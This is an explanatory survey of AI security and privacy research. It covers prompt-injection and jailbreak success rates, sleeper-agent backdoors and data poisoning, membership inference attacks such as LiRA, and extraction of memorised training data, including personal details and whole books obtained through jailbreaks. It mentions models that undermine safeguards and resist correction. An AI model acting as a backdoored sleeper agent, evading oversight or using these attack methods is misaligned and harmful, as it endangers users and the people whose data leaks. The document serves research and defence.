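The fall from 83.2% to 7.1% between two generations of the same small model is large and doesn't depend on a comparison between companies. However, the details of the test may have changed between July and autumn, and Anthropic itself published the comparison with its competitors.

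An average over scenarios can hide the ones where attacks succeed most often. A single attempt on Opus 5 succeeded 0.2% of the time. If attempts were independent and equally promising, at least one of 15 would succeed 3.0% of the time, but the measured figure is 2.0%. The gap was much wider on an older Gray Swan benchmark. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt and 63% with 100, whereas independent attempts would have reached 99%. Successes must therefore be concentrated in some scenarios, and a real attacker can choose one of those. For Haiku 5.5, the success rate within 15 attempts was 0.2% on coding tasks but 24.4% when the model operated a computer through its screen.

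Developers also put separate safeguards around the model, and these helped a lot in some settings. VentureBeat reports that attacks on Opus 4.8 as a browser agent succeeded 31.5% of the time without safeguards and 0.5% with them. It also reports that when the earlier Opus 4.6 was tested operating a graphical interface, the attack success rate by the 200th attempt was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in any of 129 browser scenarios. Even if those scenarios were a random sample of real situations, the result would be compatible with a true failure rate of about 2.3%. OpenAI said in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

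In another test, Anthropic used Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan. On coding tasks, Shade succeeded in 58% of attempts against Haiku 4.5 and fewer than one in 1,000 against Haiku 5.5. But Shade had trained on earlier Claude models, and an attacker trained on Haiku 5.5 might do better. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on a model that Gray Swan tested with the same attacker, warns against comparing such scores across models because attacks tuned to Claude may suit other models less well.

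The most useful measure of a model's resistance to jailbreaks is how long experts need to find a universal one. Davies, who leads the red team (the staff who play the attacker) at UK AISI, defines a universal jailbreak as one that reliably gets a user through a harmful process requiring many exchanges with the model, not just one that produces a single offensive answer. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reports that his team broke every leading system it tested, but that the time needed for some models rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* likewise gives a 40-fold difference in expert effort between two models released six months apart.

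The gains are uneven. Bypassing safeguards against biological misuse took about 5 hours, compared with 10 minutes for other harmful content, and open-weight models, which anyone can download, were 15 times easier to break than closed ones. In May 2026, The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* reported that Davies's team had gotten hacking tips from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT in about six hours.

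More capable models aren't automatically better at resisting attacks. In Davies's data, differences in benchmark scores accounted for less than 10% of the variation in jailbreak resistance, and Dziemian and colleagues found only a weak link between capability and resistance to prompt injection. Davies credits the progress in resistance to engineering work on safeguards.

### The argument for a worst-case standard

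Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, argued in *Worst-case guarantees* (2019) that even rare failures would be unacceptable in sufficiently powerful systems. By that standard, a safeguard would not be safe enough if it could be bypassed in seven hours or if an injection worked once in 500 attempts. He expects that a few correlated failures could eventually lead to catastrophe quickly, because a powerful model could undermine its safeguards and resist correction. Developers would then need to rule out such behaviour even on inputs that are extremely rare in training. He accepts that no system can answer every input well, so the model may be wrong or useless on strange inputs as long as it never does anything in a narrower class of unacceptable acts.

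The argument depends largely on failures being correlated. Suppose 1,000 copies of a model are running, and each has a one in 1,000 chance of failing on a given day. If they fail independently, about one copy fails per day, and its operators can repair the damage. If they all react to the same rare event, the average failure rate is the same, but nothing happens for nearly three years on average, and then every copy fails at once. Carlini and colleagues describe, without endorsing it, a similar view among alignment researchers that if alignment is all that stands between advanced models and a threat to human existence, an attack that works even once would be devastating.

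A model might also have hidden behaviour that only a rare input triggers. Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024) built such models in *Sleeper Agents*. One wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security holes when it gave the year as 2024. The hidden behaviour persisted through standard safety training, including adversarial training, most strongly in the largest models. Adversarial training taught some models to recognise their trigger more precisely, so they behaved well on the inputs the researchers had searched but still misbehaved on the real trigger. Tests on ordinary prompts, and forecasts extrapolated from those tests, would have missed this.

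The researchers planted the hidden triggers in these studies, so the results don't show that ordinary training produces them. Further training can also remove some planted triggers. In *Backdoor Attacks for In-Context Learning with Language Models*, Kandpal, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) removed theirs with as few as 500 steps, though in models of at most 6 billion weights. They found no defence that worked for users who could only send prompts.

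Planting a trigger may be easier than researchers had assumed. In October 2025, UK AISI, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute reported that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant one in models of 600 million to 13 billion weights, even though the largest model had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The trigger only made the models output gibberish, and the result may not extend to subtler behaviour such as inserting security holes.

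One way to avoid the search problem is to examine the network's internal activations. Researchers at Anthropic reported in *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024) that a simple linear classifier on these activations could predict almost perfectly when a sleeper agent was about to misbehave. They cautioned that this might work only because the behaviour had been planted.

### Living with some failures

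Most failures of current models are far from catastrophic. The models that Carlini and colleagues attacked swore at the user or gave poor advice about getting away with murder. The overall seriousness of harms like these depends on how often they happen and how bad each one is, and an average measures that well. A rule that no input may produce a swear word would block many useful answers and prevent little harm.

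Serious misuse usually takes more than one harmful answer. Suppose a project needs 30 harmful answers and each attempt has a 10% chance of getting one. The attacker then needs about 300 attempts. If monitoring catches 5% of them and closes the account each time, the attacker loses about 15 accounts. In *Evading black-box classifiers without breaking eggs*, Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2024) argue that researchers should measure attacks by the number of flagged queries, because a flagged query sets an attacker back more than one that passes. Existing attacks on classifiers made many queries that would be flagged. They cut that number by a factor of 1.5 to 7.3, though often with many more queries in total. A universal jailbreak weakens the defence that monitoring provides, because the attacker then needs few attempts, which is why UK AISI looks for universal jailbreaks in particular.

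Developers can also restrict who gets the most dangerous abilities. Claude Mythos 5.1 and Claude Fable 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic offers Fable to the public, with filters that block dangerous biology requests, and offers Mythos mainly through trusted access programs. These safeguards and restrictions don't work for open-weight models, since anyone who has the weights can run them without the filters or an account that the developer could ban.

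Monitoring is also a poor deterrent against prompt injection, because the attacker never logs in. They put the hostile text on a web page, and the accounts whose agents read it belong to the victims. If 100,000 agents read the page, even a 0.2% success rate means about 200 hijacked agents. Limits on what the agent can do are more reliable here. If an agent can read private messages but has no way to send anything out, a hidden instruction can't make it forward them, however well the attacker has worded it. The same limit also prevents an email assistant from sending email for its user.

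## Measuring leakage for the most exposed record

A model can protect the privacy of almost everyone in its training data and still expose one person completely. The usual test for leakage is membership inference. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) focused on it in *Membership Inference Attacks against Machine Learning Models* to measure the risk people take by contributing their data.

Yeom, Fredrikson and Jha (2017), in *The Unintended Consequences of Overfitting*, describe the test as a game. Someone trains a model and flips a coin. On heads they pick a record from the training set, called a member, and on tails they draw a fresh record from the same source. The attacker receives the record, queries the model and guesses which it was. Two rates describe the result. The true-positive rate is the share of members that the attacker correctly calls members, and the false-positive rate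 is the share of non-members that the attacker wrongly calls members. The attacker's advantage is

true-positive rate − false-positive rate = 2 × P(correct guess) − 1

Even a very crude attack has some advantage. Suppose a network correctly classifies 100% of its training images and 92% of new images, and the attacker says "member" whenever the network is right. The attacker's advantage is the difference between these rates, 8 points, and 54% of the guesses are correct. This attack exploits overfitting, where a model does better on its training data than on new data. Yeom and colleagues proved that overfitting is enough to make membership inference possible, but that a model can leak without it.

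The loss-threshold attack uses the size of the loss as well. The attacker chooses a threshold τ and says "member" if

loss(f(x), y) < τ

The attack needs one query and no preparation. In Yeom and colleagues' experiments, its advantage was close to that of an earlier attack that needed far more computation.

### What 51% accuracy can hide

In *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) tested the loss threshold on a CIFAR-10 network with 92% test accuracy. With equal numbers of members and non-members, it was right about 60% of the time. But among the 1% of images with the lowest loss, where a guess of "member" should be safest, it was right only 48% of the time. Among the 1% with the highest loss, a guess of "not a member" was always right.

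Many pictures are so easy that the network has almost no loss on them whether or not it trained on them, so a low loss is weak evidence that a picture was in the training set. Attackers can rule out membership from a high loss, but they rarely want to know which pictures the network didn't train on.

Accuracy can also make a dangerous attack look harmless. Suppose 2,000 people could be in a training set and half of them are. Attack A is always right about 40 of these people, 20 members and 20 non-members, and tosses a coin for the other 1,960. On average it makes 40 + 980 = 1,020 correct guesses, an accuracy of 51%. Attack B has a 51% chance of being right about each person. The two have the same accuracy, but A identifies 20 members with certainty, while B reveals almost nothing about anyone.

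The difference appears when the attacker may wrongly accuse only one non-member in 1,000, a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Attack A can still identify its 20 members, so its true-positive rate is at least 2%. Attack B can't tell which of its guesses are better, so it has to drop accusations at random, and its true-positive rate falls to about 0.104%. Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate.

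The rarer members are, the lower the false-positive rate has to be for an accusation to be credible. Suppose an attacker checks a million people, of whom 1,000 are members. An attack that finds 8.4% of members at a false-positive rate of 0.1% gives 84 correct accusations and 999 false ones. If it instead finds 2.2% of members at a false-positive rate of 0.001%, it gives 22 correct accusations and about 10 false ones, so most accusations are correct. Both pairs of rates come from LiRA (likelihood ratio attack), which Carlini and colleagues developed.

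### Comparing networks with and without the record

LiRA asks whether the network's answer on a record looks more like the answer of a network that trained on that record or of one that didn't. To find out, the attacker trains many networks of their own, called shadow models, on random samples of similar data. Half of these samples include the record and half don't. The attacker notes the probability p that each shadow model gives to the record's correct label and converts it into a score:

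φ = ln(p / (1 − p))

The probabilities themselves bunch up near 0 and 1, but these scores roughly follow a bell curve. The attacker fits one bell curve to the scores of the shadow models with the record and another to the scores of those without it. The last step is to query the real network once, compute its score, and take the ratio of the two curves' heights at that score:

Λ = N(φ; μ_in, σ_in²) / N(φ; μ_out, σ_out²)

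N is the height of a bell curve with the given mean μ and variance σ². A large Λ points to membership.

Suppose an unusual photograph has an average score of 6 when networks train on it and 2 when they don't, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. The real network gives the correct label a probability of 99.3%, which is a score of 5. That score is e^4, or about 55, times as likely with training as without, which is strong evidence that the network trained on the photograph. Suppose an easy photograph has averages of 6 and 5.5, with the same standard deviation. A score of 5 is then only 0.69 times as likely with training as without, which is weak evidence against membership. A loss threshold would treat the two photographs alike because their losses are the same. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the attacker would detect the unusual photograph 82% of the time when it was in the training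 set, and the easy one only 0.5% of the time.

A classical theorem in statistics shows that if the attacker knew the exact distributions of trained networks with and without the record, no test could find more members than the likelihood-ratio test at the same false-positive rate. LiRA only approximates this ideal, since it reduces each network to one score and assumes the scores follow bell curves. It still did much better than earlier attacks. The figures below are percentages, and the true-positive rates are at a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

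| Attack | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 true positives | CIFAR-100 accuracy | CIFAR-100 true positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss threshold | 59.4 | 0.0 | 78.0 | 0.0 |
| Test of unusually low loss, outliers only | 53.5 | 2.2 | 54.5 | 4.7 |
| Loss adjusted for each record's difficulty | 56.3 | 1.7 | 69.1 | 7.4 |
| LiRA | 63.8 | 8.4 | 82.6 | 27.6 |

The attack restricted to outliers has the lowest accuracy in the table, but it identifies members that the loss threshold misses.

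Training one of the CIFAR networks took six minutes, so the 256 shadow models took about 26 hours, and the attacker can reuse them for every record. A version that needs less computation uses only shadow models trained without the record and checks whether the real network's score is surprisingly high. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, its true-positive rate was at most 20% lower than the full attack's.

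In 2026, *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* still described LiRA as widely regarded as the best black-box attack at very low false-positive rates. It also found that LiRA's success closely follows the ratio of a model's test loss to its training loss. Developers could monitor that ratio without running an attack, but they couldn't use it to identify which records are exposed, because it is one number for the whole model. A small gap between training and test results also doesn't always mean the risk is low. Carlini and colleagues' CIFAR-10 networks were easier to attack at low false-positive rates than their ImageNet network, even though the CIFAR-10 networks had 90% test accuracy and the ImageNet network had 65%.

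### A defence that betrays one person

Even the true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate is an average over all the members. Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading*, demonstrate the problem with a deliberately absurd defence called "name and shame". It ignores everyone's data except one chosen person's and outputs 1 if that person is in the training set and 0 otherwise. The output is useless as a model and always gives that person away. In a standard evaluation over a dataset D, however, every attack on it satisfies

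true-positive rate ≤ false-positive rate + 1/|D|

where |D| is the number of records. For everyone but the chosen person, the output carries no information, so the attacker calls members and non-members "member" equally often. The chosen person can add at most one record's share. With 50,000 records and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the true-positive rate can't exceed 0.102%, which looks like nearly perfect privacy. Adding more records makes the defence look even better and does nothing for the person it betrays.

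Ordinary networks have a milder form of the same problem. Aerni and colleagues used 20,000 networks, each trained on a random half of CIFAR-10's training images, to measure LiRA's success on each image separately. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the true-positive rate was 4% when averaged over all images, as is usual, but 99.9% for the most exposed image. The images most at risk included people labelled "truck", a bird on a car, a boat on land and an airplane without wings. A network can't label such images correctly from the general pattern of their class, so it has to memorize them.

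Few researchers can train 20,000 networks to test a defence. Measuring a false-positive rate of 0.1% on a single record takes thousands of networks, because the attacker makes at most one guess about that record per network. Aerni and colleagues instead add 500 canaries, which are records built to be about as exposed as the most exposed natural record. They train 64 networks and include each canary in the training data of a random half of them. This gives 64 × 500 = 32,000 guesses, half of them about canaries the network didn't train on, so a false-positive rate of 0.1% corresponds to 16 false positives.

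The measured leakage depends heavily on the choice of canaries. With 500 randomly chosen images, the test would again give about 4%. With the 500 most exposed natural images it gives 63%, which is still far too low because exposure drops quickly after the first few. Images with random wrong labels came close to the 99.9%. Learning one of them also doesn't help the network learn the others, whereas 500 pictures of boats on land would teach it that boats can be on land, making each picture less exposed.

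### Five defences and a better baseline

Aerni and colleagues then tested five defences that offer no mathematical guarantee. They tuned each for privacy while keeping at least 88% accuracy on CIFAR-10. They had to adapt the attack and the canaries to each defence, just as researchers must adapt attacks when testing defences against adversarial examples.

HAMP replaces the network's probabilities with random ones that keep the classes in the same order. LiRA relies on those probabilities, so its average true-positive rate was only 2.1%. But the predicted label doesn't change, so an attacker can still shift and flip the image in 18 ways and record which versions the network classifies correctly. This attack nearly tripled the measured leakage.

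Self-supervised learning trains most of the network without labels, by teaching it to give similar outputs for altered copies of the same image, so a mislabeled image makes a poor canary. Aerni and colleagues instead used ImageNet images that look unlike anything in CIFAR-10 as canaries, and measured how similar the network's internal outputs were for two altered copies of each one. An attack with access to the weights reached a true-positive rate of 65%.

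SELENA trains several teacher networks on overlapping parts of the data, then trains a final network on their answers. The answer for each image comes only from teachers that didn't train on it. There is a proof that an image doesn't leak through its own query, but it doesn't cover leaks through other images. If the data contains a mislabelled photograph and a near-copy of it, some of the teachers that answer for the near-copy will have trained on the mislabelled photograph and will pass on its wrong label. The attack had a true-positive rate of 13.8% with mislabelled canaries alone, and 52.7% when the pool of canaries also included a duplicate of each. Most of the remaining misses came from networks whose training set happened not to contain the duplicate. When the duplicates were always present, the attack was nearly perfect.

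The other two defences needed no special attack. RelaxLoss keeps the training loss from falling below a set level. Data-free distillation trains the final network only on synthetic images, and some supporters had argued it was private because those images don't look like the real ones. On average, it appeared to be one of the most private of the five, but the true-positive rate on mislabelled canaries was 72.2%, the second-worst result.

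Leakage on suitable canaries was between 2 and more than 50 times the average over ordinary images, depending on the defence. Aerni and colleagues conclude that the original evaluations underestimated leakage by an order of magnitude.

Aerni and colleagues also compared the defences with DP-SGD, which clips each training example's gradient to a maximum size and adds random noise before updating the weights. Developers of other defences usually compare them with versions of DP-SGD that add enough noise for a moderately strong guarantee and therefore have poor accuracy. None of the five defences had been compared with a version that was more than 80% accurate on CIFAR-10. Aerni and colleagues used recent improvements to the training method and much less noise. One version reached at least 88% accuracy with ε above 3,000, and another reached 91% with ε above 10^8, but both values are too large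 for the guarantee to rule out anything in practice.

Both versions leaked much less than the other defences. HAMP, the best of the five on this test, leaked ten times as much as the 88% version and was slightly less accurate. Defences with accuracy similar to that of the 91% version leaked at least 5.5 times as much. SELENA and data-free distillation reached about 92% to 93% accuracy, but when the researchers pushed DP-SGD to around 92%, it no longer gave reasonable privacy either. Rare test images may be impossible to classify without memorizing similar rare training images, so gaining the last few points of accuracy may always reduce privacy for the most exposed records.

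The comparison used only one dataset. With ε this high, the evidence for DP-SGD, as for the other defences, is that known attacks did badly against it. The attacker also had access only to the finished network, and someone who could watch the training updates might do better.

### Attackers who make a record easier to expose

The records discussed so far were exposed by accident. An attacker who can add examples to the training set can deliberately make a chosen person's record stand out. In *Truth Serum* (2022), Tramèr and colleagues combined this kind of poisoning with membership inference, inference of a record's missing attributes, and extraction of training data from language models. They tested attacks on one chosen record and on everyone's records at once.

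The likelihood ratio shows how a few planted examples can help an attacker. The easy photograph had an average score of 6 in networks trained on it and 5.5 in networks trained without it. If the attacker has a copy and plants several more copies with a wrong label, networks trained without the original learn the wrong label, and their average score drops to, say, −3. In networks trained with the original, its correct label partly offsets the planted ones, and the average might be 1. The gap between the averages grows from 0.5 to 4. If the standard deviations are still 1, the chance of detecting the photograph at a false-positive rate of 0.1% rises from 0.5% to 82%.

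These scores are made up, but the SELENA result is measured evidence that one record can expose another. There, a near-copy raised the leakage of the mislabelled photograph almost fourfold. To exploit this, an attacker must already have the target's record, or something close to it, and must plant the examples before training. That is realistic when developers collect data from the open web. A differential privacy guarantee still holds when the training set is poisoned.

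An attacker who supplies the training software can even make it reveal exactly which records it used. Yeom and colleagues showed that, under common conditions, a training algorithm that doesn't overfit has a malicious counterpart that leaks this information while overfitting hardly more. They built such algorithms for image networks, which lowered accuracy by 1% to 5%. A developer who checked only the gap between training and test accuracy would find nothing wrong. In 2024, Feng and Tramèr studied a related danger they called "privacy backdoors", in which the attacker tampers with a pretrained model so that it captures private data when someone else trains it further.

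### Language models

LiRA takes a lot of compute to run on language models because each shadow model is itself a language model that has to be trained. For large models, researchers had mostly used attacks that need less compute, and these often did little better than chance. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) instead trained the shadow models, using the GPT-2 design with 10 million to 1 billion weights and more than 20 billion tokens of web text.

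The attack worked, but not very well. Hayes and colleagues report an AUC below 0.7 in practical settings. The AUC is the probability that a random member gets a higher score than a random non-member, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Their result is reassuring for the typical document, but the AUC is another average, and a few documents could be completely exposed without moving it much. The largest of these models was also far smaller than the commercial language models of 2026, so the figure may not hold for them.

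Language models that learn from a narrow collection can leak much more. *Quantifying Privacy Risks of Masked Language Models Using Membership Inference Attacks* (2022) tested ClinicalBERT, a small model trained on hospital notes. An attack using a loss threshold had an AUC of 0.662 on single notes. Comparing the model with a similar one trained on medical publications raised the AUC to 0.900, and it was 0.992 when the attacker combined all of a patient's notes.

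*An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (2025) found no clear separation between members and non-members of the training set for a model trained on structured health records, even when the test used 1,024 tokens of a patient's history. It also recommends testing individuals separately, because a result over all patients doesn't show whether a detail such as a unique diagnosis exposes one of them.

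### Patients whose records stand out

In June 2026, Knolle, Menten and colleagues (2026), in *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI*, published such a test in *Nature*, though for diagnostic models and not language models. They used seven datasets, including chest X-rays, mammograms, photographs of skin conditions, electrocardiograms and emergency-room records. For each dataset they trained 200 models on random halves of the patients and fitted two bell curves per record, as in LiRA. The AUC for a record is then

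Φ((μ_in − μ_out) / √(σ_in² + σ_out²))

where Φ converts a standard bell-curve value into a probability. A patient's score is the highest AUC among that patient's records, because the attacker needs to identify only one of them.

In every dataset, a small group of patients was highly exposed, even though the usual measure, an average over all records, was close to what guessing would give. "Privacy that only works on average has little meaning," Knolle says in Physics World's *Privacy risks from medical AI are greater than previously thought*.

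Taking the highest of many estimates inflates a score. The mammogram patients had about 18 images each, and with 200 models, chance alone could give a patient with no real exposure an AUC of about 0.57, but not 0.95, the level that Knolle and colleagues count as near-perfect. That label is generous, because if the two bell curves are equally wide, an AUC of 0.95 means that the attacker detects the record only about 22% of the time at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. The study had only about 100 models trained with each record and about 100 without it, so it couldn't directly measure detection of individual records at such low false-positive rates.

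Larger models exposed more people. For the skin photographs, no patient reached 0.95 with the smallest network. With a larger network of the same type, 1 in 10,000 did, and with two versions of a vision transformer, the rate rose to 1 in 1,000 and then 1 in 10. Diagnostic performance also improved a lot. Size isn't the only difference between the models, because the transformers had been pretrained on millions of other pictures and the second one also used sharper images. The dataset doesn't identify patients, so the researchers had to treat each photograph as a separate person.

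Rare kinds of records were often the most exposed. Mammograms with findings suspicious of cancer were almost 13 times as common among the most exposed 1% of records as in the whole dataset. The models had learned only to judge breast density and never received the cancer findings. In the emergency-room data, records of patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people with low incomes, were more than twice as common among the most exposed as overall, and records of Black patients were 31% more common.

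A real attacker won't have the hospital's data or 200 shadow models. Knolle and colleagues tried a less demanding attack on two published chest X-ray models. It used a single public model for comparison, didn't need a graphics processor, and reached AUCs of 0.61 and 0.65. The non-members came from a different hospital's collection, so the attack may have succeeded partly by telling the hospitals apart. In a real attack, members and non-members could also come from different hospitals.

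The attacker may also have only part of a record. For electrocardiograms, *SoK: Security and Privacy Risks of Healthcare AI* (2024) had found that membership inference works for a well-informed attacker but concluded that it may not be a severe risk in practice. Knolle and colleagues gave their attacker only one of the twelve signals in an electrocardiogram, or only a patient's age, sex, main complaints and vital signs. The attack was less successful overall, but some patients remained highly exposed.

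The harm is greatest when membership itself reveals a diagnosis, as it does for a study of patients with a rare disease. According to *Protecting patient privacy in clinical foundation models* (2026), the EU's AI Act requires developers to reduce the risk that a model memorizes sensitive data but doesn't explicitly address membership inference.

In Knolle and colleagues' tests, training with differential privacy reduced the patients' exposure, and more noise reduced it further. At the strictest setting, ε = 1, the AUC for some patients was still higher than the guarantee seemed to allow. The guarantee covered single records, but these patients had each contributed several.

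## Prompts that make language models repeat training data

Membership inference only works on a record the attacker already has, but an attacker can sometimes use a language model to get training records they didn't have. Researchers have extracted people's contact details, code and nearly all of a Harry Potter novel from models trained on them.

### How a passage becomes probable

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token on its list, given the text so far, and picks one. The probability that it writes a particular passage is therefore a product:

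P(passage, given the prompt) = p₁ × p₂ × … × p_T

Here p₁ is the probability of the passage's first token given the prompt, p₂ is the probability of the second token given the prompt and the first token, and so on for all T tokens.

Training raises these probabilities. The loss on each token is −ln p, so each time the training algorithm processes a passage, it adjusts the weights to make every token a little more probable after the ones before it. One such adjustment among billions usually has little lasting effect on the passage's probability. If the passage appears hundreds of times in the training data, the adjustments add up, and the model may give every token a probability close to 1.

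A language model is likely to reproduce a long passage exactly only if it is almost certain of each token. If it gives each of the passage's next 50 tokens a probability of 0.5, which would be very good prediction for ordinary prose, the chance of an exact copy is 0.5^50, or about one in a quadrillion. The chance rises to 0.5% at a probability of 0.9 per token and to about 60% at 0.99.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, found that passages with many duplicates in the training data were easier to extract, and that models trained on the same data several times repeated more of it. Larger models also repeated more. When two versions of the open model LLaMA each generated a billion tokens, the version with 7 billion weights produced about 630,000 distinct 50-token passages that matched known web text, and the version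 with 65 billion produced 2.9 million. Removing duplicate documents before training hardly changed the total for the Pythia models, which Nasr and colleagues attributed to how coarse the removal was.

The standard test for memorized text takes 100 tokens from the training data, gives the model the first 50 (about 38 words), and checks whether it continues with the other 50 exactly. The model normally uses greedy decoding, which means choosing the most probable token at every step, so the result for each passage is yes or no. By this kind of test, many language models have memorized roughly 1% of their training data.

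The standard test, which uses greedy decoding, can miss text that a model would often copy when sampling. In *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) prompted a LLaMA model with a passage from *The Great Gatsby* and sampled each token from the 40 most probable, in proportion to their probabilities. The token probabilities for the true continuation multiplied to 0.1431, so the model would copy it exactly about once in seven tries. For a 50-token continuation, that is a geometric mean of about 96% per token. But greedy decoding produced a slightly different text, with a probability of 0.1477, so the standard test would have recorded no extraction.

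Computing the 0.1431 took no sampling. Anyone with the weights and the true text can run the text through the model once and read off each token's probability.

### What ordinary use of ChatGPT hid

An attacker usually doesn't have the first half of the passage, so they have to prompt the model with something else and recognize any training data that comes out. An earlier attack on GPT-2 confirmed only about 600 memorized passages, largely because researchers had to search the web for each one by hand.

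Nasr and colleagues automated the search. They combined four large public collections of training text into nine terabytes and built a sorted index to look up any string quickly. They counted output as training data if at least 50 tokens in a row appeared in the combined collection. They chose that length after checking news articles written after a large training collection was complete. Apart from direct quotations, the articles shared no run of more than 25 tokens with that training collection, and the researchers doubled that figure to be safe.

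They then prompted gpt-3.5-turbo, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, with random scraps of web text. Only 0.02% of the 50 million tokens it generated belonged to a match. That rate was lower than any other tested model's, including that of a small open model with 1.3 billion weights. The rate for a related OpenAI model without the conversational training was 0.85%.

The researchers then found an unusual, repetitive input that made ChatGPT stop writing in its conversational style. Most of the resulting text was nonsense, but some was training data, which the model emitted about 150 times as often as before. For $200 in fees, they extracted more than 10,000 distinct passages, the longest over 4,000 characters. One was an email signature with a person's contact details. In a sample of 15,000 outputs, 16.9% contained memorized personal information. When an output seemed to contain personal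 information, the information was real 85.8% of the time.

These counts are probably too low because OpenAI's training data was secret and the nine terabytes were only a stand-in for it. The researchers searched the web by hand for 494 outputs and found 150 of them, while the automatic check had found 70.

Nobody has fully explained why the input worked. Nasr and colleagues suspect it acted like the marker that separates documents during training. Models learn to ignore everything before that marker, so this one may have ignored the conversation and started a new document.

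The researchers discovered the flaw in July 2023, told OpenAI at the end of August, and waited 90 days before publishing. OpenAI worked with them to mitigate it. The attack didn't work on any other commercial model they tried, so it now matters mainly for what it revealed about testing.

The researchers took the 1,000 longest passages they had extracted and prompted ChatGPT with the text before the last 50 tokens of each. It completed only 3.5% of them exactly, although it had written all of them under attack. The related model without conversational training completed 75%. Conversational training had taught ChatGPT to reply as an assistant instead of continuing the text, but the passages were still in its weights. Similarly, a model can still write harmful text after safety training. Nasr and colleagues therefore recommend testing the base model, which has not yet been trained to converse,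 but OpenAI had not released ChatGPT's base model.

The attacker couldn't choose whose data came out, so the attack was a poor way to find out about a particular person. Nasr and colleagues think a stronger attack might be able to target a chosen person's data.

### Whole books from commercial models

In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) chose 13 books and, in August and September 2025, tried to get four commercial models to reproduce them. They gave each model only the opening words of a book and asked it to continue, and if it did, they kept asking for more. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused until the researchers used a simple jailbreak that randomly varies the request.

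The models often changed a few words, so the researchers counted near-exact copies, but only passages of at least 100 words in the right order. Their results for the first Harry Potter novel were:

| Model | Share of the book recovered (%) | Longest near-exact passage (words) | Jailbreak attempts | Cost of the continuation requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8 | 6,658 | 258 | $119.97 |
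| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8 | 9,070 | 0 | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3 | 6,337 | 0 | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0 | 821 | 5,179 | $1.37 |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet also reproduced more than 94% of *1984*, *Frankenstein* and *The Great Gatsby*. As a check, the researchers tried a novel published in July 2025, after all four models had finished training, and none could continue even its opening.

Ahmed and colleagues say that the table does not rank the models. They tuned the settings separately for each model, mostly reported a single run, and used a jailbreak on only two. GPT-4.1's figure is only 4.0% because the model refused to continue after the first chapter. When they restarted at each chapter and retried refused requests, they recovered more text. The low figure is therefore weak evidence that GPT-4.1 had memorized less.

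Most of the other attempts recovered 10% of a book or less, and the researchers had mainly picked books that an open model, Llama 3.1 70B, was already known to have memorized. These books are famous and have many copies online, so near-complete copies of *1984* are weak evidence of how often a model would repeat a private letter that someone posted once.

The researchers told the four companies about the method in September 2025 and published 90 days later, when it still worked on some of the systems. All four models now have successors, which the study doesn't cover.

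The results bear on copyright as well as privacy. In two US lawsuits, judges had found that training on books can be fair use, but noted that the authors who sued hadn't shown the models could output substantial copies. A German court ruled that memorized text inside a model can itself be an infringing copy, a decision that was under appeal when the study came out.

### Counting copies with small changes

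An exact-match test would miss a copy that differs from the original by one comma. In the *Gatsby* example, three continuations, including the exact one, were close enough to count as copies. Their probabilities add up to 0.3579, so the model would produce one of these three more than once in every three tries. The full risk is a sum over every version that is close enough:

near-copy risk = sum of P(version, given the prompt) over all versions within the allowed number of edits

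In their March 2026 paper, Cooper and colleagues allow up to five edits, each of which inserts, deletes or replaces one token. Nobody can add up all the versions, because with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a 50-token passage has more than a trillion versions that differ from it in at most two places.

The obvious alternative is to prompt the model many times and count the near copies. If the risk of a near copy is 1%, it takes about 300 tries to have a 95% chance of seeing one. Reliably estimating a risk of 0.1% takes around 100,000 tries for each passage.

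Cooper and colleagues search for the most probable versions instead. Their method, a form of beam search, keeps 20 partial continuations at a time. At each step it extends each of them with each of the model's 40 most probable next tokens and keeps the 20 most probable results. At the end it adds up the probabilities of the continuations close enough to the original. The sum leaves out any versions the search missed, so the true risk is at least as high. In one test the sum was 89% of an estimate from 10,000 samples, and computing it took about as much computation as generating 20 samples.

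They applied this to Wikipedia passages and OLMo 2 32B, an open model with public training data. The share of passages with an extraction risk of at least 0.1% rose from 1.42% for exact copies to 2.57% for near copies. For some passages, the risk of an exact copy was zero and the risk of a near copy was over 85%. This can happen when a model always changes the same small detail, such as a spelling. A filter that blocks only exact copies would miss these near copies.

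### When a match proves memorization

A model can also reproduce a training passage without having memorized it. This happens most obviously when the prompt contains the passage and asks the model to repeat it. A model can also easily continue a list of the months even if it has never seen that particular list. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) argue in *Extractable Memorization from First Principles* that some researchers have claimed memorization on this kind of evidence.

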